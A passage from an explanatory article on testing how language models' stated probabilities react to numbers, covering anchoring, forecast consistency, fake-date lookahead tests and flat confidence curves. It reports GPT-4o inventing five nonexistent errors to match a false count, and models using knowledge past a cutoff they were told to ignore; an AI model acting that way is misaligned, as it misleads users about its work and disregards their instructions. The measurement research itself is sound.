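| GPT-4o mini | 85% | 93% | 57% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 80% | 80% | 73% | 91% |
| GPT-5 | 76% | 77% | 86% | 89% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83% | 80% | 84% | 97% |

GPT-4o mini had no trouble reading numbers written as words, since it accepted 93% of the true claims that contained them. But it failed to reject 43% of the claims in which the number was 10% too high, probably because it tolerated small differences. In one reasoning trace, a model dismissed the difference between $330,000 in the claim and $300,000 in the evidence as minor, as some human readers would.

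A model can also score high on altered claims because it tends to answer "false" in general. GPT-5 rejected almost a quarter of the original true claims. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted only 44% of true claims that gave a correct range instead of the exact figure, such as "between 20 and 30 percent" for 25 percent.

Models had more trouble with minus signs. When Aarnes and Setty changed percentages such as 4% to −4%, the best model caught 63% of the 51 false claims, and many models treated the sign as a typo. Adding examples of altered claims to the prompt raised the score of Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning from 59% to 88%, but the model then accepted 63% of unaltered true claims, down from 72%.

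A model could lower its probability from 0.95 to 0.55 and still answer "true", so the tester can ask for a probability instead of a true-or-false verdict and vary the figure in the claim. If the figure in the evidence is $300,000, the claim could use $150,000, $270,000, $300,000, $330,000 or $600,000. The probability should peak at $300,000 and fall on both sides, so the tester should analyze each side separately.

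### Thresholds and deadlines

Nobody knows the correct probability of most future events, but logic can still put some of them in order. An event that happens by the end of 2027 has also happened by the end of 2028, so

P(by end of 2028) = P(by end of 2027) + P(first happens in 2028)

The last term can't be negative, so the answer must not fall when the deadline moves later. When a threshold is raised, the answer usually must not rise. For example, a candidate who wins by at least 5 points also wins by at least 1 point. Deadline questions need careful wording, because "during 2027" and "during 2028" are separate periods and either could have the higher probability.

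Yuan and colleagues describe how this kind of check developed. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, were among those who showed that early models failed it. For example, some models predicted that sports records would get worse over time, although a record can only stand or improve. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, then proposed using such checks to evaluate forecasters before outcomes are known, and found that more consistent forecasts tended to be more accurate.

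Two more recent results seem to conflict. Filbry and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 2.5 32B on questions about politics, markets and other current events. For each of three rules they wrote ten sets of related questions. Nested events had to keep the right order, an event and its opposite had to sum to 1, and two wordings of the same event had to get the same answer. Gemini gave these answers in separate conversations:

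| First question | Answer | Related question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| When October 2026 ends, will 70% or more of Donbass be under Russian control? | 60% | 75% or more? | 80% |
| Will China blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026? | 35% | Will it not do so? | 88% |
| Will conflict between India and Pakistan cause at least 1,000 deaths before 2027? | 3% | Will the death toll reach four figures? | 10% |

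When related questions were asked in separate conversations, nearly every combination of model and rule had violations in more than half the sets. When the questions were asked in the same conversation, Gemini broke a rule in 3 of the 30 sets and Gemma in 1. A model that has just written 35% can subtract it from 100%, so the low rate shows that these models can apply the rules, but not that they would reach consistent estimates independently.

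*The best forecasters agree with themselves*, FutureSearch's analysis of nine AI forecasting agents, is more favorable. It reports that frontier agents rarely fail such logical checks outright, but gives no failure rate.

FutureSearch's agents used stronger models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They also spent several minutes and about a dollar on each forecast and read dozens of web pages, while Filbry and colleagues asked for a single number with no research.

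Research alone probably doesn't explain the gap, because the GPT-5.1 system that Yuan and colleagues tested could search the web and still broke the rules. The size of its errors also depended on the choice of questions. The probabilities it gave for an event and its opposite typically had a sum that was off by 28 percentage points on questions from prediction markets and 13 points on questions from economic and other datasets. With three or more possible outcomes, the typical error was larger on the dataset questions, at 57 points compared with 35 on the prediction market questions.

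The scoring also differed. Filbry and colleagues counted any deviation as a violation, so two wordings that got 30% and 31% would fail. FutureSearch accepts probabilities for an event and its opposite if they sum to nearly 1. Strict scoring also counts ordinary variation between runs as failures. A set of six thresholds has five steps, and if random variation reverses each step independently 20% of the time, 67% of sets will contain at least one reversal. GPT-5.1's average movement in the wrong direction was only 1.9 points per step, about what one 9-point reversal in every set of six thresholds would produce.

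A few question pairs were also imperfect. In one pair, the questions are whether Elon Musk will be removed as chief executive of Tesla before 2027 and whether he will still hold the post on January 1, but he could resign instead. Another pair uses "block" and "strike down" as equivalents, although a court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down. These cases are too few to account for the high failure rate. Running the same 30 sets several times through FutureSearch's agents would show how much of the difference comes from the systems themselves.

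When a set of answers breaks a rule, you can't tell from the rule which answer is wrong. Yuan and colleagues give the example of a model that assigns 40% to a win by at least 1 point and 50% to a win by at least 5. Changing both to 45% removes the violation, but if the true values were 40% and 30%, it would also make the first answer wrong. They trained a second model to read the reasoning behind related forecasts and revise them together. This cut violations by 82% to 90% and improved the Brier score by 9.3%. Without the reasoning, the score improved by only 2.7%.

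### Wrong direction, wrong size and erratic movement

A model's stated probability can change in response to a relevant number, but by the wrong amount or in the wrong direction. The averages below are invented and are for the inspection test at a 1% defect rate. The slope is in log-odds per tenfold increase in sample size, and wrong-way movement is in percentage points per step.

| Items drawn | 1 | 10 | 50 | 100 | 500 | Slope | Wrong-way movement |
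|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 1.0% | 9.6% | 39.5% | 63.4% | 99.3% | 3.36 | 0 |
| Wrong direction | 80% | 65% | 50% | 35% | 20% | −1.03 | 15 |
| Wrong size | 25% | 35% | 45% | 50% | 65% | 0.62 | 0 |
| Erratic | 30% | 75% | 20% | 85% | 60% | 0.43 | 20 |

A curve that steadily moves in the wrong direction often means the model has misread the claim. The falling curve here is roughly what a model would produce if it estimated the chance of finding no defective items, and its written reasoning should show whether it did. Gemini's answers about Donbass also moved in the wrong direction, but two values with one answer each are too few to tell a consistent reversal from chance.

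It is harder to detect when a probability moves in the right direction by the wrong amount, because the answers may not break any rule. Gemma's 0.643 for Xylocorein moved in the right direction from 0.25 but fell far short of the correct 0.967. In the marble test, token probabilities moved too far, reaching near certainty when only a tiny majority of the marbles were red. Without an exact answer to compare against, the tester has to rely on knowledge of the subject. FutureSearch imagines an agent that gives an 8% chance of Russia invading a European country other than Ukraine and a 7% chance of it invading Austria. Austria's figure is correctly the lower of the two, but together they imply that if Russia invades any such country, there is an 87.5% chance that Austria is among those invaded.

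FutureSearch had a model look for implausible combinations like this in real forecasts and revise them. The most accurate agent's forecasts were revised the least, by an average of 0.96 percentage points per question, and the least accurate agent's were revised the most, by 2.04. Across the nine agents, the rankings by consistency and accuracy had a correlation of 0.85. This correlation may partly arise because the reviewing model has to judge what is plausible, so it may also be correcting forecasts that are simply poor. The revisions improved the average accuracy of all nine agents, but five of the gains were small enough to be chance.

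A tester who checks only the slope can mistake erratic movement for movement of the wrong size. In the table, the slopes are 0.43 and 0.62, but the erratic curve falls by an average of 20 points per step and the other never falls. To find the cause, the tester can split the runs at each value into two halves and plot a curve for each half. If the peaks and dips appear in only one half, they are probably noise, and more runs will smooth them out. If they appear in both, the model is handling particular values differently, perhaps because it miscounts or switches methods. Yang and Zhang saw irregular curves when they turned a simple matching game into a choice between launching a luxury product and an affordable one. Models often stopped calculating the best mix of choices and tried to guess what the rival would expect, so their choices no longer followed the payoffs in any regular way.

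## Numbers that should not change the probability

A prompt can contain a price, a date or a phone's battery level that seems to have no bearing on the claim. If the stated probability moves when such a number changes, either the model has made a mistake or the number was relevant in a way the tester overlooked, and the hard part of the test is telling which.

The best-known mistake of this sort is *anchoring*, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate toward itself. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated it in people in 1974. They spun a wheel, asked participants whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was higher or lower than the number it showed, and then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel showed 10 and 45% when it showed 65.

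### The standard test and its index

The standard test asks the same question with a low anchor, with a high anchor and with none, each in a fresh conversation. The usual measure is the *anchoring index*,

AI = (E_high − E_low) / (A_high − A_low)

where A_high and A_low are the anchors, and E_high and E_low are the median or mean estimates they produce. For the wheel, this is (45 − 25) / (65 − 10) = 0.36. An index of 0 means that the anchors had no effect, and an index of 1 means that the estimates moved as far as the anchors did. A negative index means that they moved the other way.

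For the inspection claim with a 1% defect rate and 50 items, the correct answer is 39.5%. The tester adds the sentence "A random-number generator, which has nothing to do with this batch, produced the number 10", or the same sentence with 90. In an invented example, the average answers are 37% with the low anchor, 40% with no anchor and 46% with the high anchor. The index is then (46 − 37) / (90 − 10) = 0.11.

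The prompt without an anchor shows how much each anchor moved the answer. Here the low anchor lowered the average answer by 3 of the 30 points between the unanchored average and the anchor, and the high anchor raised it by 6 of 50. The index would be the same if the averages were 40% with the low anchor, 40% with no anchor and 49% with the high anchor, but then only the high anchor would have had an effect.

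The anchors should be far apart because the index divides the noise by the distance between them. With 20 runs for each anchor and a standard deviation of 3.5 points, the standard error of the index is 0.014 with anchors of 10 and 90, but 0.055 with anchors of 30 and 50.

### How far anchors move models

Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, tested eleven models on questions that a language model had drafted and people had checked. Sixty questions followed the wheel procedure. One asked whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords, and then how many it has. The other 40 began with an unrelated sentence, such as one about a slot machine stopping on 114 before a question about a pelican's weight. Most models answered each version 100 times.

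The average index on the two-step questions ranged from 0.28 for DeepSeek-R1 to 0.62 for Llama 3.2 1B, with GPT-4o at 0.34. Studies of people typically find 0.4 to 0.6. Huang and colleagues also counted how many questions anchored each model. They counted a two-step question if the difference was statistically significant and the index exceeded 0.4. They counted a question with an unrelated sentence if the sentence significantly changed the answers and the average change was more than 20%. By these rules, 22% of the questions anchored Qwen3-235B with reasoning on, and 61% anchored Qwen2.5 0.5B.

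Both measures count a shift away from the anchor the same as a shift toward it. Ordinary variation between runs also inflates the 20% measure. The models all date from 2025 or earlier.

A model's written answer can stay the same while the probabilities behind it shift. In *Anchors in the Machine*, Valencia-Clavijo (2025) tested for such shifts by scoring all 101 answers from "0%" to "100%" by their token probabilities, rescaling these to sum to 1 and using them to calculate the average answer. The questions copied the wheel experiment but asked about other groups, such as Asian countries in the UN. The original question about African countries served only as a positive control because it is so famous that it may have been in the models' training data. With anchors of 10 and 65, the median shift among six small open models was 7.2 points, an index of 0.13. Tversky and Kahneman's participants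 shifted by 20 points, though on a different question. The models' estimates still mostly rose with the anchor with other pairs of anchors 55 points apart.

An unrelated sentence might also change an answer just by being there. To control for this, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, paired each slot-machine sentence with a copy that replaced the number with X's of the same token length. They gave two Qwen and two Llama models 100 questions with nine numerical options each, and averaged the answers over 20 orderings of the options. Compared with the X version, low anchors lowered the average answer by 4% to 14% of the range of options, and high anchors raised it by 2% to 20%. If the options run from 15 to 49 days, 20% is about 7 days. The number itself must have caused these shifts, but it was also one of the nine options, so the models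 may have favored an option that matched something in the prompt.

### When a number may be a hint

People rarely mention a number without a reason, and models learn from what people write. Someone who asks whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords probably didn't pick 2,500 at random, so someone unsure of the answer can reasonably move their guess toward it. The two-step test therefore measures both anchoring and reasonable inference.

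The problem is worse when the prompt presents the number as a fact. *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (Yang, 2026) tested how many errors six models reported in 123 essay passages, each with three to seven known errors. One prompt stated that the passage had "exactly" two more errors than it did, and another stated two fewer, so the stated counts differed by four. The counts reported by two GPT and two Claude models differed by 3.3 to 3.7, an index of 0.82 to 0.94. The counts from two Gemini models differed by only 0.1 to 0.2, but these models reported too few errors under every prompt, so Yang doesn't treat this as resistance to the number.

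In one passage with four errors, GPT-4o found only one real error, "theirselves", when the prompt gave no count. When the prompt gave a count of six, it reported the same error and added five unsupported ones, four of them spaces that weren't in the text. This may be anchoring, but Yang notes that it could equally be imitation or obedience to the instruction. A stated count is relevant to a request to find the errors, even when it is false. The experiment shows that a wrong number in the instructions can determine the answer, which is a different failure from being influenced by an irrelevant number, such as one from a slot machine.

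One way to separate inference from anchoring is to keep the number and change where it comes from. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, did this with 50 questions about factual quantities. The anchors were the true value multiplied by 1.5 and divided by 1.5. In one version they came from an unrelated random-number generator, and in the other from a "reliable reference source". Because the quantities varied enormously in size, the index used logarithms:

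AI = [ln(E_high) − ln(E_low)] / [ln(A_high) − ln(A_low)]

If the true value is 900, the anchors are 600 and 1,350. Estimates of 870 and 960 would give ln(960 / 870) / ln(1,350 / 600) = 0.12. The average results, with 95% intervals, were:

| Configuration | Random number | Reliable source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.03 (−0.15 to 0.09) | 0.43 (0.30 to 0.56) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.02 (−0.07 to 0.10) | 0.49 (0.38 to 0.60) |
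| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low reasoning | 0.04 (−0.05 to 0.19) | 0.22 (0.13 to 0.32) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high reasoning | 0.03 (0.01 to 0.07) | 0.01 (−0.21 to 0.16) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.04 (−0.92 to 0.97) | −0.02 (−0.85 to 0.49) |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.95 (−0.20 to 2.24) | −0.37 (−1.40 to 0.44) |

Estimates from GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 hardly changed in response to a random number, but moved nearly half the distance between the anchors when the same numbers were attributed to a reliable source. That is roughly how a sensible person would respond. The two models could already answer 80% and 70% of a trial set, and a model that can recall the answer doesn't need an anchor. But recall can't fully explain why the random numbers had so little effect, since the same numbers moved the estimates when attributed to a reliable source. Neither kind of number affected Gemini with high reasoning, so its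 results can't separate good judgment about sources from recall of the answers.

The intervals for the last two models are too wide to support a conclusion. The anchors differ by a factor of only 2.25, so a single question whose two estimates differ by a factor of ten has an index of 2.8, and a few such questions can dominate the average.

These were estimates of quantities, but Jhang also tested stated probabilities, using labels instead of numbers. The models read descriptions of 32 everyday decisions and gave the probability that one option was better for the person concerned. When the prompt explained that a random draw had made an option the current arrangement or the default, the label moved the answer by less than 2 points on average in every configuration, although the uncertainty for Qwen3 8B was several points either way. When an independent adviser who had reviewed the person's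 circumstances recommended an option, the probability moved by 50 to 72 points.

The same design works with a range of numbers. For the small company with twelve months of cash, the tester can vary a percentage from 10 to 90 and attribute it either to a random-number generator or to an analyst who has read the accounts. The model's stated probability should rise with the analyst's percentage but not with the generator's. If it rises equally with both, the model is anchoring or copying. If the prompt omits the origin, the results can't be interpreted, because a model might reasonably take an unexplained 80% as somebody's estimate.

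The inspection test does not have this problem, because its prompt already contains all the relevant information. Even an expert's estimate adds nothing, so any change in the model's stated probability is an error.

Anchoring experiments commonly use wheels, slot machines and random-number generators to produce the irrelevant number. A model that recognizes such an experiment may change its probability less than it would in response to a stray number in ordinary text. A second version of the test with a more mundane number, such as an invoice number, is therefore useful.

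### A battery at 70% and a gut feeling of 70%

Stray remarks are closer to what real users write. Andrews and Sarkar tested seven of them on GPT-OSS-120B in their stock-return task, where the model gives probabilities for 14 related events in separate conversations. Each remark followed the list of past returns, under a heading that described it as an additional note from the person requesting the forecast. In one note, the person mentioned that their phone battery was at 70%. In another, they admitted to knowing little about forecasting but had a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%. In a third, they mentioned having about 10% of their savings in the company. The other four notes contained no numbers and mentioned a morning coffee, fear about the stock, optimism and a love of gambling.

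Most of the notes made the answers significantly less coherent. The notes about a gut feeling and optimism had the largest effects, but those about coffee and a battery also had significant effects. Some notes raised the guaranteed betting profit from 0.002 to around 0.02, which puts the answers about 2 percentage points away from coherence.

Andrews and Sarkar measured whether the answers to related questions fitted together, so this result does not show that the battery note pulled answers toward 70%. Such a pull is only one possible cause of the mismatch. If the note moved every answer a tenth of the way to 70%, an event at 30% would rise to 34%, its opposite would stay at 70%, and the two would sum to 104%. But mentioning a morning coffee also made the answers less coherent, even though it contained no number, so the battery note might have had its effect merely as an extra sentence.

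The measure can also miss a shift. If an optimistic note raised the stated probability of a positive return from 50% to 60% and lowered that of the opposite outcome from 50% to 40%, both answers would have moved by 10 points but would still be coherent, because they add up to 100%.

To find out whether the 70 matters, a tester could try the prompt with battery levels of 10%, 40%, 70% and 100%, and also with a sentence that says only that the phone is charging. If the battery level acts as an anchor, the stated probabilities will rise with it. If the effect comes from the extra sentence itself, the probabilities will differ from those given without the sentence but will not change with the battery level.

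Some notes are also less relevant than others. Andrews and Sarkar concede that optimism about a stock might have some basis, and a gut feeling is at least weak evidence. But they argue that a model that takes such a note into account should still give coherent answers. They are right if the model sees the same note with every question, as it did here.

### Reasoning and other remedies

Huang and colleagues tried several remedies on two older models. This table gives the share of questions that still anchored each model:

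| Remedy | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7% | 40.0% |
| Instruction to think carefully about the question | 36.8% | 43.0% |
| Helpful background knowledge | 50.5% | 40.0% |
| Second turn to improve the answer | 38.4% | 48.0% |
| Further training on unanchored conversations | 33.3% | 37.0% |
| Setting a standard for the answer before giving it | 24.7% | 40.8% |

Asking the model to be careful did not help. Background knowledge made Llama much worse, possibly because it added more text and numbers, though Huang and colleagues did not test that. The last remedy, a form of two-stage reasoning, worked well for Llama. For Qwen, it cut the share from 43% to 35% on the two-step questions but raised it from 35% to 50% on those with an unrelated sentence.

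The two models that reasoned before answering had the lowest shares of the eleven, at 22% and 25%. But GPT-4o reached 27% without reasoning first, and the models also differ in size and training, so the gain from reasoning may be small. A fairer comparison would vary the amount of reasoning within one model. This is possible with Gemini 3.8 Flash, but its index for random numbers was already 0.04 at the low reasoning setting, so more reasoning could barely reduce it.

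Jhang also asked for five weighted estimates instead of one. The index for random numbers fell from 0.95 to 0.34 in Qwen3 8B and rose from 0.04 to 0.20 in gpt-oss-120b. Both changes were well within the noise, so there is no good evidence that the format prevents anchoring.

Reasoning should help most when the model can calculate the answer, because a correct calculation doesn't use irrelevant numbers. For everyday judgments, no method in these studies works reliably, so a user who can delete the irrelevant number from the prompt should do so. Owusu and colleagues cite earlier findings that a model's confidence affects how much an anchor shifts its answer.

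### Changing only the date

A date can be the number that should not matter. Economists often test a forecasting model on the past by giving it the data available at the time and comparing its forecast with what happened. A language model may have read about what happened, so they instruct it to ignore everything after a cutoff date. Eliseev and Seleznev, of the Bank of Russia, devised the fake-date tests in January 2026 to check whether models obey. Their first test compares two prompts such as these:

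| | Real date | Fake date |
|---|---|---|
| Use no knowledge from after | May 15, 2002 | May 15, 2002 |
| Today's date | May 15, 2005 | February 15, 2030 |
| US interest rate, growth and inflation | 3.0%, 3.6%, 3.5% | 3.0%, 3.6%, 3.5% |
| Forecast the interest rate on | May 15, 2006 | February 15, 2031 |

The dates for the growth and inflation figures also shift, to keep the fake prompt consistent. Other prompts ask for growth or inflation a year ahead. The cutoff is always three years before the real date, so knowledge of current events has little effect on the forecast.

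Eliseev and Seleznev used 80 quarterly dates from May 2005 to February 2025 and three models that answer without a separate reasoning stage: Kimi-K2 Instruct, Qwen3 Instruct and DeepSeek-V3.1. They collected 100 forecasts for each version of each prompt at a temperature of 0.7. To compare the two sets, they used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic,

D = max over x of |F_real(x) − F_fake(x)|

where F(x) is the share of forecasts at or below x. If 80% of the real-date forecasts are at or below 1% but only 30% of the fake-date ones are, D is at least 0.5. They then shuffled the 200 forecasts between the two sets 10,000 times to see how often chance alone produces a D that large.

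Every model failed the test for all three variables, even after a correction for testing 80 dates. With a million shuffles for the November 2008 data, the corrected p-value was at most 0.00008. The gaps between real-date and fake-date forecasts were widest around the financial crisis of 2007–2009 and the pandemic of 2020. For 2010–2012, the real-date forecasts of the interest rate were nearly always close to zero, where the rate stayed, while the fake-date forecasts were often higher.

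The two prompts describe the same economy, but the models learned a great deal about 2008 in training and nothing about 2030. A model that kept to the cutoff would use no knowledge of what happened in either year, so its forecasts should match. The mismatch therefore points to *lookahead bias*, the use of information that a forecaster at the time was not supposed to have.

Eliseev and Seleznev read a random sample of replies for two dates. In November 2008 the interest rate was 1%, growth 0.8% and inflation 3.7%. With the real date, the models mostly interpreted these figures as the start of a recession. With the fake date, their replies put more emphasis on the risk of inflation, and their forecasts for all three variables were higher. Kimi-K2 mentioned events from after its 2005 cutoff, such as stress in the financial system. DeepSeek often gave an argument that seemed suspicious only when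 compared with its reply for the fake date. The figures for May 2021 were similar, with growth of 0.4% and inflation of 4.2%, but the real date produced higher growth forecasts because the models had information about the recovery from the pandemic.

Most of the knowledge visible in these replies came from the three years between the cutoff and the stated date, and the replies rarely referred directly to anything later. They therefore show that the models used knowledge from after the cutoff, but not that they recalled the outcome. Eliseev and Seleznev suspect that remembered outcomes also affected the forecasts without appearing in the explanations, but their test can't determine whether this happened.

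Several other explanations are possible. A model might follow the cutoff when the stated date is in the past but not when it is in the future, in which case the real-date forecasts would be sound. It might follow the cutoff both times but use different information from before the cutoff. Its forecasts might also depend on the digits themselves, for instance on whether the year is odd or even, or whether it is common in science fiction.

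To check how much the date matters on its own, they set the cutoff at August 2025, close to the models' release, and moved the stated date forward as far as 2035. This usually changed the forecasts far less than replacing the real date with the fake one. However, some of Qwen3's growth forecasts varied with the month, though its forecasts still differed clearly when the real and fake dates fell in the same month. With the statistics for February 2025, swapping one future date for another changed Qwen3's growth and inflation forecasts about as much as replacing the real date with the fake one, so the test provides little evidence about memory for that quarter.

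The check only covered stated dates up to ten years after the cutoff, but in the main test 2030 could be almost 28 years after it. A careful forecaster who knows nothing about events after 2002 might trust that knowledge less in 2030 than in 2005, and so give a different forecast from the same figures. A tester could measure this by keeping the 2025 cutoff and comparing 2028 with 2053, since no model has training data from either year.

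## Reading a flat response: firm knowledge or insensitivity

Suppose a tester varies the sample size in the inspection prompt at a defect rate of 10%, and the model answers 99% for 50, 100 and 500 items. An equivalence test confirms that the curve is flat. The correct answers run from 99.5% to almost exactly 100%, so 99% is close to correct each time. But a model that answered 99% for every inspection, whatever the numbers, would produce the same curve.

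Flat curves have several common causes:

- The number is irrelevant and the model treats it that way, as it should with the price of the items.
- The true probability is close to 0 or 1 over the whole range tested, as it is here.
- The scale or rounding hides the movement, as when a model answers in steps of five at a defect rate of 0.01%.
- The model ignores the number. It might notice the defect rate, for example, and pay no attention to the sample size.
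- The model repeats a stock answer such as 95%, or hedges with 50%.

A flat curve is correct when the number is irrelevant or the claim is nearly certain. Rounding can also flatten the curve, but that is a fault in the measurement. A model that ignores the number or gives a stock answer shows *insensitivity*, meaning that its stated probability does not change with the number when it should.

The height of a flat curve is the first clue to its cause. If the answer stays at 40% as the price varies, and the correct figure is 39.5%, the model has probably done the calculation. A flat line at 50% looks like a hedge, while one at 99% could come from almost anything on the list.

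### Why flatness alone says little

Bayes' rule shows how weak the evidence is. Suppose a model that knows the answer would produce a flat curve 95% of the time, and an insensitive model 90% of the time. (These rates are invented.) If the tester starts with even odds, the probability of knowledge after seeing a flat curve is

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90) = 0.51

The sweep has raised the tester's confidence in one of the two explanations only from 50% to 51%. More runs won't help much, because they only make it more certain that the curve is flat, and both firm knowledge and insensitivity predict a flat curve.

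A positive control helps because the two explanations predict different results for it. Suppose its curve moves 90% of the time if the model has the knowledge and 10% of the time if it is insensitive. When the control moves, the odds of knowledge become

(0.95 / 0.90) × (0.90 / 0.10) = 9.5

or about 90%. When the control stays flat, the probability of knowledge falls to about 10%. Nearly all the information comes from the control.

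The result also depends on the starting odds. A tester who began by thinking insensitivity three times as likely as knowledge would reach only 76% after the control moved. The tester can multiply the odds like this only if the results are independent once the cause is known. A second control with the same rates would raise 90% to 99% if it were independent, but a near-copy of the first would add almost nothing. For a real model, the tester can estimate the rates by running pairs of claims with known formulas and counting how often the controls move.

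### Flat answers from people and models

People also give flat answers. In one survey, respondents said how much they would pay for nets to stop migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. Each person saw only one number of birds. They offered $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. Psychologists call this *scope insensitivity*.

Forecasts can show the same pattern. In a study of the Syrian civil war, ordinary forecasters gave the Assad regime a 40% chance of falling within three months, and a separate group gave it a 41% chance of falling within six. "Superforecasters", people with exceptional forecasting records, gave 15% for three months and 24% for six. If the chance of collapse was the same every month, 41% over six months implies 23% over three, and 24% implies 13%. The superforecasters were close to consistent, although no one had seen both questions. The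 ordinary forecasters did unusually badly on this question; on others they responded to the time frame, but too little.

Their answers of 40% and 41% are in the right order, so a tester who checked only the order would have passed them. Builders of AI forecasters know about this failure, and *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) includes a warning about it in a prompt for a forecasting agent. In the prompt's example, a forecast of 40% for 12 months might go with 10% for three months. A constant monthly chance would give 12% for three months.

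An informal test from 2023 found scope insensitivity in GPT-3.5. The question was what percentage of revenue a company might reasonably spend to solve a problem if each affected employee lost one day of work a week to it. The share of the workforce affected varied between prompts. In separate chats, the model gave the same answer for every share above 25%. Asking for its reasoning didn't remove the insensitivity, and neither did making the problem so severe that affected employees couldn't work at all. But when all the questions were put in one chat, starting with the smallest share, the suggested spending rose with the share affected.

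The model could evidently use the number, though asking the questions in rising order gave it a strong hint. GPT-3.5 is long obsolete and the test was quick and rough, so on its own it is weak evidence about current models.

A much more careful study from October 2026 found a similar contrast. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, had models rate how it would feel to win or lose between £0.20 and £12, from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy). They fitted curves in which the strength of the rating is proportional to

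amount^ρ

Doubling the amount doubles the rating when ρ = 1 and makes no difference when ρ = 0. When nine models rated each outcome in a separate prompt, ρ ranged from 0.01 to 0.37. For GPT-4o mini it was at most 0.03, so multiplying the amount by 60 would strengthen the rating by at most 13%.

Two of the models also rated the outcomes in other ways:

| How GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5 rated the outcomes | ρ |
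|---|---|
| Each in a separate prompt | 0.16–0.20 |
| One at a time, with their earlier ratings in view | 0.34–0.56 |
| All in one prompt | 0.87–0.98 |

The models then chose between a sure amount and a gamble. GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5 were among five models that took the gamble at least 94% of the time when it was worth more on average than the sure amount, and at most 10% of the time when it was worth less. GPT-4o mini took it 54% of the time even when it was worth less. So some models with nearly flat ratings used the amounts well and another used them poorly, and nobody could have distinguished them by their ratings alone.

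These were ratings of feelings, which have no correct value, and a person's pleasure might also grow more slowly than the prize. The models may have handled choices better because a choice puts two amounts side by side.

### High confidence without knowledge

Current models often leave little room for movement. *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) followed the confidence of Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro over five turns of conversation. On factual and technical questions it stayed at about 98% to 100%. On open-ended questions, where Claude started at about 87%, its confidence fell to about 78%. The flat curves on factual questions may be a *ceiling effect*, the loss of measurable movement because the answers are already at the end of the scale. (At the lower end it is a *floor effect*.)

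A model can report near-maximum confidence without knowing the answer. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Cacioli, 2026) tested seven small open models on 524 trivia questions. On average, 91.7% of the confidence ratings were 95 or higher, although most of the models answered only 59% to 76% of the questions correctly. Two models never gave a rating below 50. Still, the models' average confidence tended to be lower on harder questions, with a correlation of 0.50, so the few lower ratings carried some information about difficulty.

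Cacioli rejects a set of ratings as uninformative if it has fewer than three distinct values or if more than 95% of the ratings fall on the same side of 50. This check is useful before a sweep, but the tester should run it on a mixture of likely and unlikely claims, because even a perfect model would fail it on the inspection claim at a defect rate of 10%.

One extreme assumption can also make a whole curve flat. Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, described a man and a woman at a hospital, one a doctor and the other a nurse, to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models estimated the chance that the man was the doctor, then learned that the man (or in other sessions the woman) had recently performed surgery, and estimated it again. They also estimated what share of doctors and nurses perform surgery. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the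 person who operated is the doctor are

odds after = odds before × (share of doctors who operate / share of nurses who operate)

In 99% to 100% of trials, the models put the share of nurses who operate at exactly 0%. The person who operated must then be the doctor, whatever the starting probability was. If instead 30% of doctors and 1% of nurses operate, a starting probability of 20% that the person is the doctor rises to 88%, and one of 80% rises to 99%. As the starting probability increases, the answers of a model that reasons correctly would therefore stay flat under the first assumption and rise under the second.

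The order of the questions affected whether Claude reached the ceiling. All 210 of its final answers were exactly 100% when it estimated the shares first, but the median was 95% when it estimated them last. A tester who finds a curve stuck at the ceiling should check what came earlier in the conversation. Both models are old, but the arithmetic applies to any model that treats a rare event as impossible.

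Stated confidence can also stay nearly the same when the content of the claim changes. Xia and colleagues drew ten answers to each question from eleven models, all from 2025 or earlier, and grouped the answers by meaning. They measured how much confidence differed between the most common meaning and the least common one, beyond the ordinary variation among answers with the same meaning. Stated confidence differed by 0.03 on one set of questions and 0.07 on another. The token probability of "True" differed by 0.18 and 0.25, which suggests there was a larger difference to detect. The models stated almost the same confidence in contradictory answers, at most one of which can be right.

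The usual measures of quality can miss this insensitivity. In a simulation, Xia and colleagues included a rule that based its confidence on the difficulty of each question, without using the answer. Its calibration error was only 0.01, and it gave a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one 83% of the time. A model could get similar scores by basing its probability on the topic of a claim and ignoring the number in it.

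Owusu and colleagues summarize an earlier study by Owusu and Feldman (2026), which found that confident models can resist an anchor even when they are wrong, while models with low confidence remain susceptible even when they are accurate. A flat curve in an irrelevant-number test is therefore much better evidence of how firmly a model holds its answer than of whether the answer is true.

*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) found both extremes of anchoring in one model, gpt-oss-120b. On general-knowledge questions, its median anchoring index was 0.000, so the anchors had no effect. On questions about invented quantities, which it couldn't have known, the index was 0.90 to 1.01, so it practically repeated the anchor. That may be reasonable when the anchor is the only information available, but a tester who used only familiar facts would have wrongly concluded that the model was immune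 to anchoring.

### Follow-up prompts

The cheapest follow-up tests need only a change to the prompt. They should start with the positive control, because it usually changes the odds most. For the inspection claim, this is the same sweep at a defect rate of 1%. The table shows how three imaginary models with the same flat curve might respond to this and two other tests:

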